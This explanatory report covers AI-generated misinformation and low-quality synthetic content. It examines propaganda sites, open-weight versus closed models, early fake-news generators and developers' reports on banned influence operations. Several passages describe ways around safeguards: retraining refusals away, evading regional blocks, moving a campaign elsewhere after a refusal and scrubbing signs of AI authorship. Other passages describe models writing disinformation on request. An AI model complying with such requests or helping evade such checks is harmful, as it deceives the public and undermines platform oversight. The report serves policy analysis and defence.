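# AI-generated misinformation and low-quality synthetic content in the misuse debate since 2023

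## What counts as AI misinformation and low-quality synthetic content?

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading material made by a generative AI model, a program that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The debate about misuse is largely about text produced by large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Synthetic content is a broader category that includes anything made wholly or mostly by an AI model, whether true or false, useful or useless.

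In 2023, much of the worry was that people would download language models, run them where no one could monitor them, and mass-produce fake news. Attention has since shifted to the large number of machine-written articles that publishers put online for advertising money, many apparently produced with commercial chatbots. It is hard to judge whether this shift was justified while "fake news", "propaganda", "AI content" and "slop" are used as if they meant the same thing.

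### Falsehood, deceit and carelessness

A machine-written article may be false, intended to deceive, or one of thousands published without anyone reading them first. Any of these properties can occur without the others, though people tend to picture them together when they think of AI misinformation.

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intention of whoever spreads them. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) and *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) both distinguish the two by intent. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes misinformation as unintentional deception, which excludes disinformation. The broader definition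 suits machine-written text better, because an outsider can often check whether an article is false but can seldom check its publisher's intent.

Microsoft published a travel guide to Ottawa that listed the city's food bank among the sights not to miss. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, called the guide AI-generated and a perfect example of slop. The food bank is real and presumably nobody meant to deceive tourists, but the entry is worthless, and one attentive reader could have cut it before publication.

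In 2024, Google's AI-written search answers suggested that non-toxic glue would help cheese stick to a pizza. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce its subject. The false claim was misinformation but not disinformation, because nobody at Google meant to mislead people.

Some misinformation is polished. DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian propaganda campaign, helped spread a fabricated story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress, according to *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes DC Weekly's fabricated stories as carefully crafted, and counts only a little over a dozen of them on a site that posted 22,889 articles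 between April and November 2023.

The other articles were mostly news that the operators had taken from real outlets, much of it later reworded by a language model. This news made the invented stories look more credible. An accurate article can therefore serve a deceptive purpose that fact-checking will not reveal. The term "influence operation" is useful here because it means an organised attempt to sway opinion that deceives people about who is behind it, even if the content is accurate. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an extreme case. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, checked 36 articles on the website of a supposed expert institute and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including real scholarship published under the wrong names.

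Propaganda need not involve falsehood either. Klincewicz and colleagues give the example of a news outlet that reports crimes by white citizens as "crime" and crimes by immigrants as "immigrant crime". Every report could be correct while the pattern misleads. Political use of AI is also not always concealed. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, because open use carried less legal and reputational risk and they wanted to persuade people more than to fool them. The Taiwanese fact-checkers and officials worried about efforts to distort how common an opinion appears to be. For example, a hundred reworded comments with the same opinion may contain no false statement and still mislead readers about how many people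 hold it.

### How a machine-written article gets online

Operators usually start with someone else's text, such as a news story, a press release or a rival's article, because a model can't produce real news without source material. DC Weekly took other outlets' stories long before it used AI. Until September 2023, it copied them almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own.

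Next a model rewrites the text. It keeps the facts, people and quotations but changes the sentences, so searching for a distinctive phrase no longer leads to the original. Wack and colleagues could still match many of DC Weekly's rewritten stories to their sources, because both versions appeared on the same day with the same pictures. Rewriting can also translate a story or change its slant. Notes that the model had left in published articles showed that DC Weekly's operators wanted a cynical tone toward the US government and NATO. Changing the tone let them use stories from mainstream outlets whose own tone did not suit them. Other leftover text showed a model scoring candidate stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to run.

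The site then publishes the result. DC Weekly used an off-the-shelf professional template and invented its journalists. After switching to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that other, unseen changes at the site contributed to the increase. They did not use the two months just before the switch as the baseline, because output had fallen then and the comparison would have exaggerated AI's effect.

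An article must reach readers to earn money or persuade anyone, so the last step is advertising or promotion. Many commercial sites rely on programmatic advertising, in which automated systems place advertisements without regard to the quality of the page. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, a running count by the news-rating company NewsGuard, point out that well-known brands unintentionally fund such sites. Political operators promote their articles instead. Williams and colleagues describe the usual sequence: fake social media accounts spread a false news article, their posts make it look like a topic of public interest, and replies to those posts add to that impression.

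An operation can use a model for any one of these tasks without using it for the others. In the case of the supposed expert institute, ChatGPT users in Russia generated the social media posts, but the articles those posts promoted did not come from OpenAI's models. Evidence that an operation used AI therefore does not show that AI wrote its articles.

### Open-weight and closed models

Whether anyone can interfere with such misuse depends partly on the model. A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are fixed by training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. A closed model stays with its developer, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) admit in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation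 Models* that this division is crude, since developers can release models with many degrees of openness, but it captures what matters for misuse.

Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's service, where staff can log and investigate them. The developer of an open-weight model sees nothing by default when someone runs it at home. If a customer rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host knows which model is running, and the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host.

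Developers train both open-weight and closed models to refuse certain requests. Users can undo this in an open-weight model by training it further. The developer of a closed model keeps control of the safeguards, although Kapoor and colleagues note that similar problems arise when it lets customers retrain the model. In February 2026 Bloomberg Government reported, in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, that ChatGPT had declined to help a person with links to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But when Williams and colleagues put 2,200 requests for election disinformation to 13 models, both open-weight and closed, most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections. The models dated from 2019 to early 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how current ones behave,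 but it does show that closed models don't always have effective safeguards.

The two differ most sharply in how far access can be cut off. OpenAI could ban the accounts that promoted the supposed institute, even though their users had disguised their location to get round its block on Russia, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A ban still covers only one company's models. OpenAI (2026), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported that operators may use different companies' models at different points in their work, which leaves each company with a partial view. The public record is also skewed towards misuse of closed models, because developers can detect and report it.

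Debates about which kind of AI model is more dangerous often use the term "threat model", which comes from computer security. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do, how much money and effort it would take, and what would stop them. A state propaganda office with salaried writers calls for a different threat model than one person earning money from ad clicks, even if both use the same chatbot.

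Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow. DC Weekly was deceiving readers with copied articles before it used an AI model to rewrite them, so the marginal risk in its case is any harm the rewriting added.

### The word "slop"

The word "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s and food waste in the 1800s, then came to mean rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Victorians already used it for sentimental literature. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces its online use to 4chan, an anonymous message board where people in the 2010s applied it to things such as lazy, interchangeable films. The insult was therefore already in use when image generators such as Midjourney appeared.

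People began using "slop" for AI material in general in the spring of 2024. On 8 May Willison quoted a social media post from the day before, which predicted that "slop" would become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. In a comment that The Guardian quoted that month, he argued that before "spam" had a name, it was not clear to everyone that unwanted marketing messages were bad behaviour, and he hoped the new word would do the same for unreviewed AI text. The New York Times had an article on the term by 11 June, and Bach (2024), in *Slop*, shared its opening with a mailing list of dialect scholars. Oxford University Press's *Oxford Word of the Year* (2024) records that Oxford's lexicographers measured a 332% rise in the AI sense during the year and shortlisted the word, but "brain rot" won.

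The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense of "slop" in June 2025. That year Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop" as its word of the year, Merriam-Webster chose "slop" in December, and The Economist also chose "slop", as Axios (2025) noted in *"Slop" to the top*. In January 2026 the American Dialect Society voted "slop" the word of 2025. On 1 December 2026 Oxford University Press chose "slopaganda", which *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* defines as low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and distribute widely online. Klincewicz and colleagues said in 2025 that they had coined the word, but Oxford found it in use in the 1920s, when it meant something shoddy or thoughtless.

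Definitions of "slop" differ in what they cover. Merriam-Webster's requires that the content be made with AI and adds that it is usually produced in quantity. Cambridge's covers any content of very low quality, "especially" from AI. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026), the American Dialect Society's announcement, describes slop as "most typically" AI-made. Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025) specifies that the user did not request it and that it often contains errors. Willison's shorter definition is "unrequested and unreviewed", with no mention of quality. None of these definitions requires that slop be false or intended to deceive. Merriam-Webster's own examples range from convincing fake news to talking cats.

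The disagreement persists even when people have a text in front of them. Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors judge the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers. The editors agreed on whether a text was slop overall about as often as they would by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. That measure can understate agreement when one label is uncommon, but an alternative that allows for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21. Yet the editors largely marked the same passages as faulty, with overlaps of 64% to 80%. They saw mostly the same faults but differed over how many make a whole text slop. The researchers also point out that human writing can be slop.

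Ordinary users seem to care less about falsehood than one might expect. Li and Banks sorted 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop, mostly concerning images and video, and placed 108 under visual defects such as melted faces, 68 under enjoyment, and 39 under factual distortion.

The definition of "slop" that best fits machine-written articles is low-quality synthetic content published in bulk with little human care, whether or not it is false. A count of AI-written pages would therefore include some that are not slop, because some publishers check the model's output, and a count of slop could include accurate articles. Readers have to infer how much care a publisher took. NewsGuard's analysts need evidence of little human care before they list a site as an AI content farm, so they look for accidents such as a chatbot's error message left in a published article.

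## What did people fear before 2024, and why were open models blamed?

People feared machine-written fake news before ChatGPT existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It listed four such applications: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

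At the time, AI researchers normally published their models, so the announcement made releasing a model look like the dangerous step. Much of the later argument about open-weight models started from that idea.

### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, with larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. During that time, its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). They sorted possible abusers into amateurs, people with moderate programming skills who might build tools for web spam, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. Some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they understood little about machine learning, and the discussion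 had declined by mid-May. Nobody seemed to be writing code to misuse the model. The researchers concluded that the two lower tiers posed a less immediate threat than they had thought. They could not conclude this about states, because they had little means of observing their work.

By the last stage of GPT-2's release, the practical question was how much more harm the full model could do than the smaller versions already online. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next size down 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cited the small gap between the top two as a reason to publish. Students at Brown University had also published a similar model, so withholding the full model would no longer keep the capability from a determined user.

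People disagreed about whether the caution was worthwhile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in 2019 that hinting at dangers without backing them up had its own risks, though it left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in an online AI magazine, defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The staged release could not settle the disagreement, because GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and a model that unreliable may not have been worth misusing.

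*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a fake-news generator that a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built so that researchers could study the threat before it became common. A user supplies some of an article's details, such as the website, date and headline, and Grover writes the rest. Given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it can write the article in the style of The New York Times, invent an author, and then replace the headline with a more realistic one.

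The team paid online workers to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, human-written propaganda, and Grover's version of each. Three people rated every article. The original propaganda scored 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's version scored 2.42, while Grover's versions of real news scored lower than the originals. To emphasise style, the researchers had asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. The experiment therefore shows that Grover could make crude propaganda look more professional, but not that readers believed the propaganda or changed their minds.

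Zellers and colleagues nevertheless argued for releasing Grover, partly because it was the best available detector of its own writing. A detector built from Grover and trained on 5,000 of its articles could tell Grover's writing from human writing with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. They also argued that secrecy would achieve little, because the data and computing for the largest version had cost only $35,000. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers added that existing models needed too much human direction to do significant damage, and that the real danger was larger models that a rich adversary could train in private. The team published the smaller versions, shared the largest with more than 30 research groups, and later released it publicly.

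The argument from detection did not persuade Solaiman and colleagues. Their own detector, built from a different kind of model that was not designed to write text, recognised the full GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI had also published text samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 while it was still withholding the larger models. Defenders can therefore do much of their work using a model's output, without its weights. The argument from cost holds up better, at least where adversaries have $35,000 and some engineers.

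Two details from 2019 look more important now than they did then. Zellers and colleagues listed advertising revenue alongside propaganda as a motive for fake news. Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI observed that getting consistently convincing text still took a lot of human oversight. They expected this difficulty to encourage someone to build a public online service that produced synthetic text at scale, which they thought would make misuse possible for unskilled people.

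### GPT-3, a closed model

OpenAI unveiled its next model, GPT-3, in 2020 but did not publish the weights. Customers could use it only through the company's servers, and at first they had to tell OpenAI what they wanted it for. People still worried about disinformation. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) obtained access, tried GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, and published the results in May 2021 as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*.

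GPT-3 was best at writing many different short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. It also wrote medium-length stories well from just a headline. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant, although that test was small, and it easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. With a person's help, it took minutes to produce messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups, often using stereotypes and racist language. In the last test, the proportion of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages on the subject. GPT-3 wrote the messages but people selected them, so the result measures what a person and a model can do together.

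CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation operation but could help them produce far more material of moderate to high quality. GPT-3's weaknesses, such as a lack of focus and a tendency towards extreme views, mattered less for disinformation than they would for honest writing. CSET recommended that defenders focus more on the fake accounts that spread the messages than on who or what wrote them.

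All of these results came from a closed model. Open-weight models entered the argument as the reason a developer's controls would eventually fail. Ben Buchanan, one of the report's authors, said in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that open-source versions of GPT-3 would probably emerge and make the technology much harder to restrict. Huawei had already built a Chinese-language model of similar size and planned to give it away.

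### The forecasts of January 2023

The fullest set of predictions came from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023), written by researchers at OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory. It drew on a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers considered separately how language models might change the actors who run influence operations, their behaviour, and the content they spread.

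Before 2024, people who worried about misuse expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and give an advantage to firms that run campaigns for hire. Small demonstrations had already shown what one person could do. A Harvard medical student had used GPT-2 to write comments for a public consultation in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. In 2022 another researcher further trained a downloadable model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there.

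They predicted that campaigns would grow and that operators would test more versions of a message before spreading it widely. Operators might also adopt new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. They expected the content to become more persuasive, especially when propagandists wrote for a country whose language or culture they did not know well. It would also be harder to discover, because investigators often found networks of fake accounts by looking for identical text, and a model can word every post differently.

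Goldstein and colleagues supported the prediction about cost with a calculation. Suppose a person can write *h* posts an hour or review *r* machine-written posts an hour, and a proportion *p* of the machine-written posts are usable. A reviewer then approves *r* × *p* posts an hour. If the model costs almost nothing to run and reviewers earn the same as writers, using the model saves money whenever *r* × *p* is greater than *h*. For example, if only one machine-written post in five is usable, the model saves money as long as a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

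This calculation also applies to closed models. A closed model adds a fee for each post, but if it writes better than the open-weight alternative, more of its posts are usable and reviewers waste less time. The clearest advantage of open weights for a propagandist is that no developer can notice the campaign and cut off access.

The researchers also identified four stages at which someone could intervene:

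1. When developers build a model, they could make its output easier to detect, or governments could restrict the chips needed for training.
2. When people seek access to a model, its developer could screen customers, limit how much they generate, or decide not to publish the weights.
3. When operators spread the text, platforms could require evidence that an account belongs to a real person, or adopt a common system for recording where content came from.
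4. When readers encounter the text, media literacy campaigns or AI tools could help them judge it.

Goldstein and colleagues thought no single measure would be enough. Open-weight models were the main weakness of the second stage, restricting access to models, because limits on a closed model only work if propagandists can't get an equally good one elsewhere. In September 2022 the largest private models were still two to three times the size of the largest ones anyone could download, although some much smaller downloadable models already rivalled GPT-3 on certain tasks. Goldstein's group warned that the gap might soon close if developers published more models or somebody leaked one.

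They also listed several unknowns, including when easy-to-use text generators would become publicly available. They thought text might follow the same pattern as AI-generated profile pictures, which had become common in influence operations after a website began producing them for any visitor. ChatGPT, a closed model, had appeared a few weeks before they published. It was free and required no technical skill.

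### What the LLaMA leak changed

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that it intended to share only with approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. The image generator Stable Diffusion had also leaked in 2022. Its developer had planned to offer it as an online service before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

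LLaMA made the problem of downloadable models more immediate. Meta reported that a version with 13 billion parameters did better on most standard tests than GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger. That version could run on a single powerful graphics card. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning an even smaller version into an assistant that followed instructions. People could now generate text of roughly the quality that CSET had tested two years earlier, and no developer could monitor them. In July, Meta released Llama 2 and this time let the general public apply for the weights.

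The best closed models were improving too. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the Stanford project, so the leak gave propagandists an unmonitored model but not the best one. But the leak undermined the plan to control misuse by restricting access. Critics of open release could now point to a capable model that its developer could not monitor or recall, and users could remove any safeguards it had.

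Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation that supports democracy, tested how easily someone could misuse open models. In *Open to misuse?*, Giannaccini and Kleineidam tried small versions of Dolly, Falcon and Zephyr, all released in 2023. They needed only basic coding skills and a subscription to an online computing service. They asked each model directly for racist and conspiratorial material, then tried indirect requests, such as asking it to write as someone sceptical of vaccines.

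Dolly and Zephyr reliably produced what they were asked for. Falcon gave confused or evasive answers, perhaps because it was a weaker model. Dolly's writing was poor and its posts were often the wrong length, whereas Zephyr wrote well-structured posts with suitable hashtags. Zephyr once warned that its answer was problematic, but this was too rare to count as a safeguard.

Giannaccini and Kleineidam showed that misuse was easy and cheap, but they used only a few requests of each kind and tested no closed model. Williams and colleagues found that closed models do not reliably refuse such requests either, so without a comparison the test cannot show how much of the danger came from openness.

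### How much risk did open release add?

Kapoor and colleagues centred their 2024 paper on this missing comparison. They proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models compared with closed models and older technology. For disinformation in 2023, the steps lead to roughly the following analysis.

1. Identify the threat. An analyst has to specify who would misuse the model and for what, since a state agency and a spammer have different reasons to fear a ban.
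2. Establish the existing risk. Russia's effort to interfere in the 2016 US election relied on hundreds of people and no language model. By 2023 a propagandist could also use ChatGPT, so an analyst has to count what closed models already made possible.
3. Consider the existing defences. Social media companies look for suspicious patterns in accounts' connections, internet addresses and timing, which can give away a network whoever wrote its posts. Searching for repeated text works less well against a language model, but closed models can vary their wording too.
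4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A good study would compare operators who have an open-weight model with operators who have only closed models or hired writers. Neither CSET nor Democracy Reporting International made that comparison.
5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the new risk. A developer cannot ban the user of a downloaded model, but a social media company can still remove the fake accounts. This is less help against a propagandist who publishes on a private website and attracts readers through search engines.
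6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes, for example, that developers of closed models look for misuse and act on it. It also depends on how good open-weight models become.

On this analysis, the case against open-weight models was plausible but unproven. Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about misuse more generally. They looked at seven kinds, including disinformation, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They suggested the debate had been so contentious partly because studies had covered different steps.

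A defender of restrictions could reply that the framework requires evidence that may arrive too late. Nobody can recall published weights, so a lack of evidence of added harm is a weaker argument for releasing a model than for making a reversible decision. This reply is strongest for sudden, severe harms and less convincing for disinformation, which people were already producing in quantity and which platforms can keep fighting after a model's release.

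Both sides also had a stake in the debate. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, contributed to the 2023 forecasts, while Kapoor's co-authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish open-weight models. Still, both groups acknowledged points that favoured the other side. Goldstein and colleagues warned that restricting access would concentrate power in a few companies, and Kapoor and colleagues accepted that developers of open-weight models can do little to monitor misuse.

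### Was the supply of text ever the limit?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a more fundamental objection that applies to both kinds of model, arguing that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They responded to the warnings that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

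More misinformation doesn't necessarily mean that people see more of it, because there was already far more online than anyone consumed. Its reach is limited by how many people want it and whether anyone can get it in front of them. Research on the 2016 US election, which Goldstein and colleagues also cite, found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news. If a small group seeks out most of the fake news, a thousand extra articles will mainly compete for the same readers.

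On quality, they pointed out that people could already make convincing fakes with older tools, and that much successful misinformation is crude but appeals to people because it fits what they already believe. Reliable news organisations can also use AI to improve their work. Personalised messages still have to reach the right people, which requires data and a means of distribution that a language model does not supply. There was also limited evidence that personalising political messages makes them much more persuasive.

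This argument works well against the fear that fake news would overwhelm the public, and it explains why a hundredfold fall in the cost of writing need not cause a hundredfold rise in harm. It is weaker where the audience does not choose what to read. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others. Legislators read such emails as part of their job, so low public demand for fake letters does not protect them.

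The claim about persuasion might also be weaker for chatbots, since they can respond to a person's own objections. Goldstein and colleagues had cited a study led by Altay in which talking to a chatbot made people more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. That chatbot gave accurate information, and people had to choose to talk to it, so the study is only indirect evidence about propaganda. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument was also about people who read misinformation, so it does not directly cover websites that earn money from visitors who arrive by accident, or text that publishers hope search engines and chatbots will pick up.

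### Which predictions can later evidence check?

Some of the forecasts were easy to check. The predicted leak of a capable model happened within two months, and the public text-generation service already existed by then. Growth in output is also measurable for sites whose archives survive, such as DC Weekly.

Researchers can test whether machine-written propaganda persuades people by showing it to volunteers. It is harder to tell whether it changed anything in a real campaign, such as those for the 2024 elections, because voters see many other messages at the same time. The prediction that more people would start producing propaganda is also hard to test, because if companies expose more operations, there may be more of them or investigators may have become better at finding them.

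To check whether open-weight models became the main tool, investigators need to know which model wrote a text. They can sometimes tell, as in later cases where operators moved from closed models to open-weight ones, but the developers of closed models have far better records. A lack of known open-weight cases would therefore be weak evidence that such cases were rare.

The prediction that propaganda would become harder to discover is the most difficult to test, because undiscovered operations do not appear in the evidence. Exposed operations can still provide indirect evidence. If investigators increasingly find them through account records and operators' mistakes, and seldom through repeated text, that would fit what Goldstein and colleagues expected.

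## Are open models or closed commercial systems writing this material?

The view that people worried about the wrong models in 2023 depends on the claim that closed commercial systems, rather than open-weight models, write most synthetic content. The claim is probably right for ordinary commercial slop, though the evidence is indirect. It is unproven for state propaganda, where at least one large Russian network very likely runs open-weight models on its own servers, and investigators have no good way to tell how many others do the same.

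Published articles aren't labeled with the model that wrote them, so investigators have to infer it. They look for chatbot phrases accidentally left in the text and read developers' reports about banned accounts. They can also compare a text's style with the output of known models, or consult figures on which models people use. All of these methods identify some models more easily than others.

### Phrases left in published text

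An operator who publishes a model's output without reading it may publish the model's remarks along with the article. In June 2025, Silver City News, a fake American local news site, ran an "exclusive" about leaked NATO intelligence that ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise while keeping the key details. The example comes from *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a study by the security company Recorded Future of the Russian network behind the site.

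A note like that is good evidence that a model rewrote the article, but it rarely shows which one, because most chatbots use similar wording for apologies, refusals and comments on their own work. Even a model's description of itself can be misleading, since an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's answers may name OpenAI as its maker.

Counting leaked phrases is also a poor way to compare models, because a refusal message can only come from a model that refuses. Some of the propagandists that OpenAI caught in 2024 had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusals on social media and their own websites. A web search for such messages will miss anyone using a model with its safeguards removed. A search for confused replies to instructions has the opposite bias, because weaker models produce them more often. NewsGuard's analysts rely partly on leaked error messages to identify AI content farms, so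 their list can't show which models such sites use overall.

Careful operators leave no telltale phrases, and some remove signs of AI. One user, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics and sometimes asked for text without em-dashes, the long dashes that many readers associate with chatbots. A Ghanaian news site published one of the articles with a sentence garbled because somebody had deleted its dashes.

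### Style and usage figures

Researchers can train software to distinguish the writing of several known models, then use it to estimate which one wrote a new text. The method should work best on text that resembles the training samples. Machine-written news is harder to attribute because the model is usually rewording somebody else's article, and an editor or a second model may then change the result. The software can only choose among the models it was trained on, so it may assign text from a newer model, or from a retrained open-weight one, to the wrong family.

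Small error rates can distort the totals. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and is run on 1,000 articles, 950 by ChatGPT and 50 by an open-weight model. It correctly labels 45 of the 50 but also mislabels 95 of ChatGPT's articles as open-weight. The open-weight count would be 140, almost three times the true number. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for this, but a rate measured on clean samples may not hold for reworded news.

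Usage figures have a different weakness because they cover everyone who uses AI. Very few ChatGPT users run a content farm, and a farm that publishes thousands of articles may be a single customer. Downloads of open-weight models are no better a measure, because one downloaded copy can be used to write a million articles or none. Popularity is still a reasonable starting point for guessing what a small publisher uses, but it is much less informative about a government agency with its own servers and staff.

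Neither writing style nor usage figures can therefore establish which models write slop or propaganda. Developers' records are better evidence, at least for the developers' own models.

### OpenAI's reports on banned accounts

When OpenAI investigates an account, its staff can compare what ChatGPT wrote for the user with what later appeared online, and they sometimes find exact matches. In one case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated batches of comments that staff traced to accounts on both platforms with no declared connection to Rybar. Staff can also rule out OpenAI's models as the source of a text, but then they usually can't tell which other model wrote it, or whether any model did.

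OpenAI's public reports on influence operations began with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). Later reports include *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the August 2026 report on the supposed expert institute, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). These five reports cover 14 operations.

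| Report | Influence operations | Main uses of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five: two Russian, one Chinese, one Iranian, one by a company in Israel | Comments, articles and translations; identities for fake accounts; fixing code |
| February 2026 | Four: three with Russian or Russian-speaking users, one Chinese | Posts, comments and articles; the Chinese user mostly polished status reports |
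| June 2026 | Two, both Chinese | Short comments and images; work reports |
| August 2026 | One, Russian | Social media posts promoting the institute |
| October 2026 | Two: one Russian, one Iranian | Internal reports (Russian); articles under invented names (Iranian) |

The full total is higher, because OpenAI also exposed operations in 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes one of them, a Chinese campaign about the South China Sea and Hong Kong. Larger totals in the press cover more than propaganda. For example, the technology site Parameter reported that OpenAI had disrupted over 40 malicious networks since 2024, a figure that includes surveillance and cybercrime.

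The table also shows that "used ChatGPT" may describe very different activities. The Iranian group in the 2024 report used ChatGPT to write and translate long articles, which it published on its own website. The Russian operators in the October 2026 report mostly used it to update their superiors on their work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that making fake material with AI was a minority of their workload. Much of what their fake research centre published appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Counting both operations as "AI propaganda by a closed model" would hide important differences between them.

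All five operations in the 2024 report combined AI-generated material with other content, including human-written text and memes copied from elsewhere. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that the operators were "mixing the two" rather than giving up on human writing.

In October 2025 OpenAI also reported that it was increasingly finding operators who appeared to use several models. A Russian operation, for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. The user who wrote about African politics asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to change an uploaded image that Gemini had apparently made. The finished image became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya, so the page may be the work of more than one model.

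### The Chinese operation that used both

One case in the series began in mid-October 2025, when ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later the same user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign that closely followed the rejected plan. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

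OpenAI's investigators checked what they could of the report and found a hashtag it mentioned, which called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". It had appeared on several platforms from late October, often in posts from newly created accounts. The cartoons and English comments they found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. One company's refusal therefore did not stop the campaign, although it may have made the operators' work less convenient.

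Other documents that the user asked ChatGPT to edit described a much bigger effort. One claimed that 300 people in a single province worked on influence operations. The operators used AI for translation, writing and monitoring their targets, and they appeared to rely mainly on locally run open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. A monthly report mentioned experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm these claims. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate in reports to their superiors, and "experimented with" is weak evidence of regular use.

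OpenAI learned that the operation used open-weight models only because an official used an OpenAI model to polish reports about it. If the official had used a Chinese model instead, OpenAI would have no record of the operation.

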